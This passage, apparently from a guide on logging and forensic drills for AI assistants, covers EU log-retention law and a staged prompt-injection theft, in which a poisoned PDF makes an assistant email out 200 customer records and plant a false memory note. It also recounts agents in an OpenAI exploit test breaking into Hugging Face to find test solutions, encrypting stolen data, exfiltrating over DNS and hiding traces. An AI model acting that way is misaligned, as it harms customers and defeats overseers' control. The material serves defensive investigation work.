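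When tools run on the provider's machines, as in ShadowLeak, nobody can later investigate which addresses the agent visited unless the provider keeps those addresses or returns them to the customer. The agreement should therefore require the provider to send the customer a list of tool calls and destinations with each answer.

Zero retention can also make model copying harder to detect, because providers find related accounts partly by comparing prompts. They could compute measures of similarity before deleting the text, but if they later thought of a better measure, they could not apply it to the deleted prompts.

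### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has three main provisions on logs, all for *high-risk* systems. These are systems for uses listed in the Act, such as some hiring and credit decisions, and certain systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems, so in practice their providers | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
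| Article 19 | Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply or use it under their own name | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the records to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring of the system in use. It doesn't mention data theft. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

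The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. The minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, describes the same exception for providers under Article 19. Financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep the logs with their other regulatory records. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a company that relied on a 180-day product setting would fall slightly short.

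None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

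The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it finds water-damage claims, while the insurance uses on the Act's list include risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. If the company later used the assistant to price health policies, the company could become both provider and deployer of a high-risk system.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the assistant because it handles personal data. Article 5 requires *data minimisation*, which means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. Companies may also keep data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The article sets no number of days, so the company has to justify the period it chooses.

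The company could use the long dwell times in espionage cases to justify keeping email recipients for 400 days. It would need a separate reason to keep every customer's full text that long. Replacing names with tokens doesn't take the log outside the GDPR while the company holds the list that turns the tokens back into names. The company can't freely reuse a security log for another purpose, such as measuring how fast its clerks work.

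A company could reconcile the AI Act's minimum retention period with the GDPR by keeping its event records for six months or more and deleting the text of prompts sooner, provided that the remaining records still serve the Act's purposes. Article 12 of the Act requires a record of relevant events but does not generally require the full text of every prompt.

### Whether to store less or more

Storing less text protects privacy because nobody can steal, misuse or demand in court what the company never kept. The log contains conversations that exist nowhere else, which in Chat & Ask AI's database included users' questions about suicide. Security staff can point out that the customer database already holds some of the same records, but different people may be able to read the log, and it may be less well protected.

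A log of customer tokens would let a company measure a theft without keeping any conversations. This would address the security argument for storing more, which is that customers' privacy also suffers when a company cannot measure a theft and has to send everyone the same vague warning.

A better argument for keeping text is that nobody knows in advance which text will matter. If researchers discover a new form of prompt injection in October, the company can search its July records for it only if the text still exists. Privacy advocates can reply that this would justify keeping everything forever, since any text might become useful.

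The disagreement depends largely on how often investigators need old text after a late discovery. Mandiant's dwell times show how late discovery can be, but not how often metadata would have been enough. The insurance company could reasonably start by keeping text for 90 days and metadata for 400, because investigators can use metadata to work out whom to warn, which is the most urgent question.

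The company can keep the text of suspicious requests for longer than the rest. If 1% of requests meet its criteria, keeping their text for 400 days means storing 400,000 requests instead of 40 million. The criteria can catch only attacks somebody has anticipated, but they can be broader than the rules for alerts, because nobody has to read each request immediately. If the criteria include the memory-note condition from the company's alert rules, the company will still have the request that created the false "audit" note on day 120.

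## Testing whether a theft could be reconstructed

The insurance company's logging is adequate if an investigator who wasn't there during a theft can use the records to answer six questions about it. Good settings and long retention periods don't prove that the company could work out what happened. The table gives the right answers for the poisoned PDF, along with answers that sound reasonable but aren't good enough.

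| Question | Right answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A claimant, through instructions in a PDF that the assistant read while working for clerk-0381 | clerk-0381 |
| What did the assistant read? | The records of 200 customers, with a list of their names | Some customer records |
| Where did the data go? | intake@example.net | Out through the mail server |
| How much left? | All 200 records, about 400 KB | Unknown, but the query returned 200 records |
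| When did it begin? | Monday at 09:02, when the claimant uploaded the PDF | Tuesday at 14:10, when the query ran |
| Has it stopped? | Yes, the PDF is gone, and no memory note or saved script from it remains | Yes, no more emails have gone to that address |

Each inadequate answer could lead to a mistake, such as disciplining an innocent clerk or leaving the false "audit" note in the assistant's memory. The hourly test events can't reveal these problems, because they check whether each system writes its record but not whether anyone can combine the records into a correct account. To test that, the company has to stage a theft and have somebody investigate it.

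### Running the drill

1. **Write the answer key.** Someone outside the investigating team lists the steps of the staged theft, say 20 of them, with the time, user, cause, data and destination of each. A senior manager approves the plan in writing.
2. **Plant synthetic records.** The organisers add 200 invented customers and a test claim with a PDF attached. These customers must be different from the decoys, whose alert would give the drill away.
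3. **Run a harmless leak.** The assistant sends the invented records to a mailbox that the company owns. The organisers use an account that can read only the invented customers, so a mistake can't expose a real one.
4. **Withhold the details.** The investigators get only the sort of clue that starts a real case, such as a complaint that an invented customer has received a strange email. Nobody tells them the date, the clerk or the tool.
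5. **Score their account.** The organisers compare it with the answer key, step by step.
6. **Repair the gaps and repeat.** The next drill should use a different tool, or the company will learn only that it fixed the last problem.

If the investigation starts 120 days after the leak, the drill also tests whether the retention periods are long enough. The organisers should note when the first alert went off and when somebody acted on it, because the two times can be far apart.

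### Coverage and attribution

Suppose the logs contain 17 of the 20 planted steps, and the investigators tie 12 of them to the right user and cause. The two main scores are

coverage = 17 / 20 = 85%

attribution = 12 / 20 = 60%

The gap between the scores shows what to fix. Three steps left no record, so the company needs to add logging for them. Five left a record that nobody could tie to its cause, and fixing that usually requires shared identifiers rather than more logging.

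The attribution score should be the share of all 20 steps that the company could attribute. Dividing the 12 attributed steps by the 17 recorded ones would give 71%, but a company could then raise its score by recording less. If it stopped logging the five steps it couldn't attribute, it would score 12 out of 12.

The test should count wrong attributions separately, because each one may accuse an innocent person. If the investigators name a user and cause for 15 steps and get 12 right, one attribution in five is wrong. A team that leaves those three steps blank gets the same attribution score but does less harm.

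Every step also counts equally toward the scores. If the only missing record is the email to the outside address, coverage is 95%, but the investigators can't say how much data left or where it went. A company should therefore require correct answers to all six questions as well as good scores.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the next drill finds a record of all 20 steps. The logs may still miss some events, because a small test can easily fail to include one. If each step has a chance p of going unrecorded, the chance of missing none of n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

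(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is called the *rule of three*. For 20 steps it gives 15%, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. Even after a drill with no misses, the logs could therefore still be missing about one event in seven. The company would need 60 steps without a miss to bring the bound down to 5%, and 300 to bring it down to 1%. For the first drill, which had three misses in 20 steps, the corresponding bound is about 34%, so true coverage could be as low as 66%.

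These bounds assume that the steps are independent and representative of real thefts. Steps that use the same tool are rarely independent, because one setting can remove all their records. If the 20 steps use four tools, and each tool records either everything or nothing, the drill amounts to four tests, and the exact bound rises to 53%. A drill with 20 steps spread across 20 tools and types of event therefore gives much stronger evidence than one with 20 emails.

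Making the planted thefts representative is harder. The organisers can plant only the kinds of theft they have thought of, and these may be the same kinds they had in mind when they set up the logging. Asking an outside team to design every second drill would help, but no such measure can give a bound for an attack that nobody imagined.

### A real investigation without an answer key

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

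Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside its systems. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over a customer's code sandbox at another provider and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. They matched the entries with the company's own records from its API (the interface that other programs use), its dataset-processing machines and the programs running on them.

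The sandbox logs showed the commands the agents sent, and the platform logs separately recorded what happened when those commands arrived. Nobody knows what share of the agents' activity the 17,600 actions represent, because there is no complete list to compare them with. Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs, and the agents may have done things that neither source recorded.

Some of the evidence was in the logs but unreadable because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators found after they reproduced the agents' encryption key. A drill with a plain-text leak would have missed this problem, so at least one planted step should use encoded text.

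Reading 17,600 actions at two minutes each would take nearly 590 hours. Hugging Face used language models instead, which did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company. Investigators should run drills with the model they plan to use in a real case, because a refusal during a drill doesn't delay a real investigation.

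### What the investigators could establish

The six questions can be applied to the Hugging Face case too.

| Question | Best answer | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agents running two OpenAI models | Hugging Face's first investigation could not identify the models |
| What did they read? | Five customer datasets apparently connected to the test, passwords and some internal data | The contents of messages that nobody deciphered |
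| Where did the data go? | The outside sandbox, public pages on Hugging Face and an account at another service | Who else copied it from the public pages |
| How much left? | At least four private code repositories and several private files, one of 731 MB | Whether more left by routes that the reviewed logs didn't cover |
| When did it begin? | The agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production machines on 11 July | Whether earlier activity in May was connected |
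| Has it stopped? | The last recovered action at Hugging Face was on 13 July | Agents at OpenAI reused leftover keys on 19 July |

Hugging Face could describe the intruder's actions in detail on 16 July but didn't know which model had carried them out. It referred to an "autonomous agent framework" and reported the case to law enforcement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. Only OpenAI had the records needed to connect the actions to particular models and test runs.

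The two companies shared no trace identifier, so they connected their investigations through matching credentials and other details. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

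The start date depends on what counts as part of the attack. OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face passwords on 13 May and again on 26 May, when they created a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity, which belonged to an unrelated research job, was connected to the July intrusion.

On 19 July, six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a storage area at OpenAI. They used the keys to regain administrator access to Artifactory, the server that supplied the test machines with software. The access that the earlier agents had gained at OpenAI was still usable after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. To answer the sixth question, investigators have to find everything an intruder left behind as well as the intruder's last action.

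### How much "no evidence" is worth

Hugging Face reviewed network flow logs, which record the source, destination and amount of traffic, and found no bulk extraction from its internal database. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't mean no data left.

The value of a negative finding depends on coverage. Let q be the probability, before anyone checks the logs, that data left by some further route, and let c be the chance that the logs would reveal it. If a search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

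q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 30%. An empty search reduces the probability to 6% if the logs would reveal 85% of such leaks, but only to 26% if they would reveal 20%. A company that has run drills has at least a rough estimate of c and can tell its customers how much a finding of "no evidence" lowers the probability of a leak.

Flow logs are good evidence against one enormous transfer but much weaker evidence against many small ones. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public information, reports that the agents used DNS lookups to extract data and tried to remove traces of their work. Both findings are consistent with Hugging Face's conclusion about bulk extraction, but they are reasons not to extend it to every kind of leak.

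Outsiders could investigate because the agents had stored tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* catalogues 544 files from two of these repositories, of which researchers retrieved 510. The files included a temporary cloud password that stayed valid for some hours after the agents posted it. Anyone watching the repositories could have used it, so Hugging Face's investigators had to consider thieves other than the agents.

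The uploads covered only 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. The researchers could reconstruct parts of that period command by command, but they couldn't determine the purpose of one change to a stored software image. Because recovering an action doesn't always reveal its cause, a drill needs separate scores for coverage and attribution.

### How long discovery took

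The agents reached Hugging Face's production machines on Saturday 11 July, and its security team had cut off their network access by Monday 13 July, so discovery took about two days. According to noze's summary, several security systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or gave them a high enough priority. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677 of the recovered actions, or about one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

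OpenAI took longer, although its monitoring had picked up related activity before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
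| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed | Responders found an intrusion, took the server offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI noticed 11 days later and connected the activity to Hugging Face the day after that, 23 days after the alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

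On 27 June, the responders had the records and had correctly identified the test that was causing the activity, but the on-call staff misjudged how serious it was. More recording would not have fixed that decision. The first three factors in the detection formula were fine, but the fourth failed. A drill can test this judgement if the organisers let the alert reach the staff who would normally handle it, without telling them that it is a drill.

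A delay in discovery also delays any warning to the people affected. OpenAI learned of the June 2026 access to an Australian Medicare portal, and notified the government, some time after it happened. The insurance company can measure its delay by continuing the drill until someone has drafted a correct notice to the 200 invented customers. Investigators who answer all six questions in a week may still need another week to list the names.

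An investigation can go well through luck even when the company's logging is poor. In an investigation by OALABS, over 1,000 agent sessions had survived on a compromised server by chance. Hugging Face, too, could not have counted on finding the agents' logs on somebody else's machine. Organisers should therefore score each drill twice, first using only the company's own records and then adding anything the investigators find elsewhere. If attribution is 40% on the first score and 60% on the second, the company should plan around 40%.
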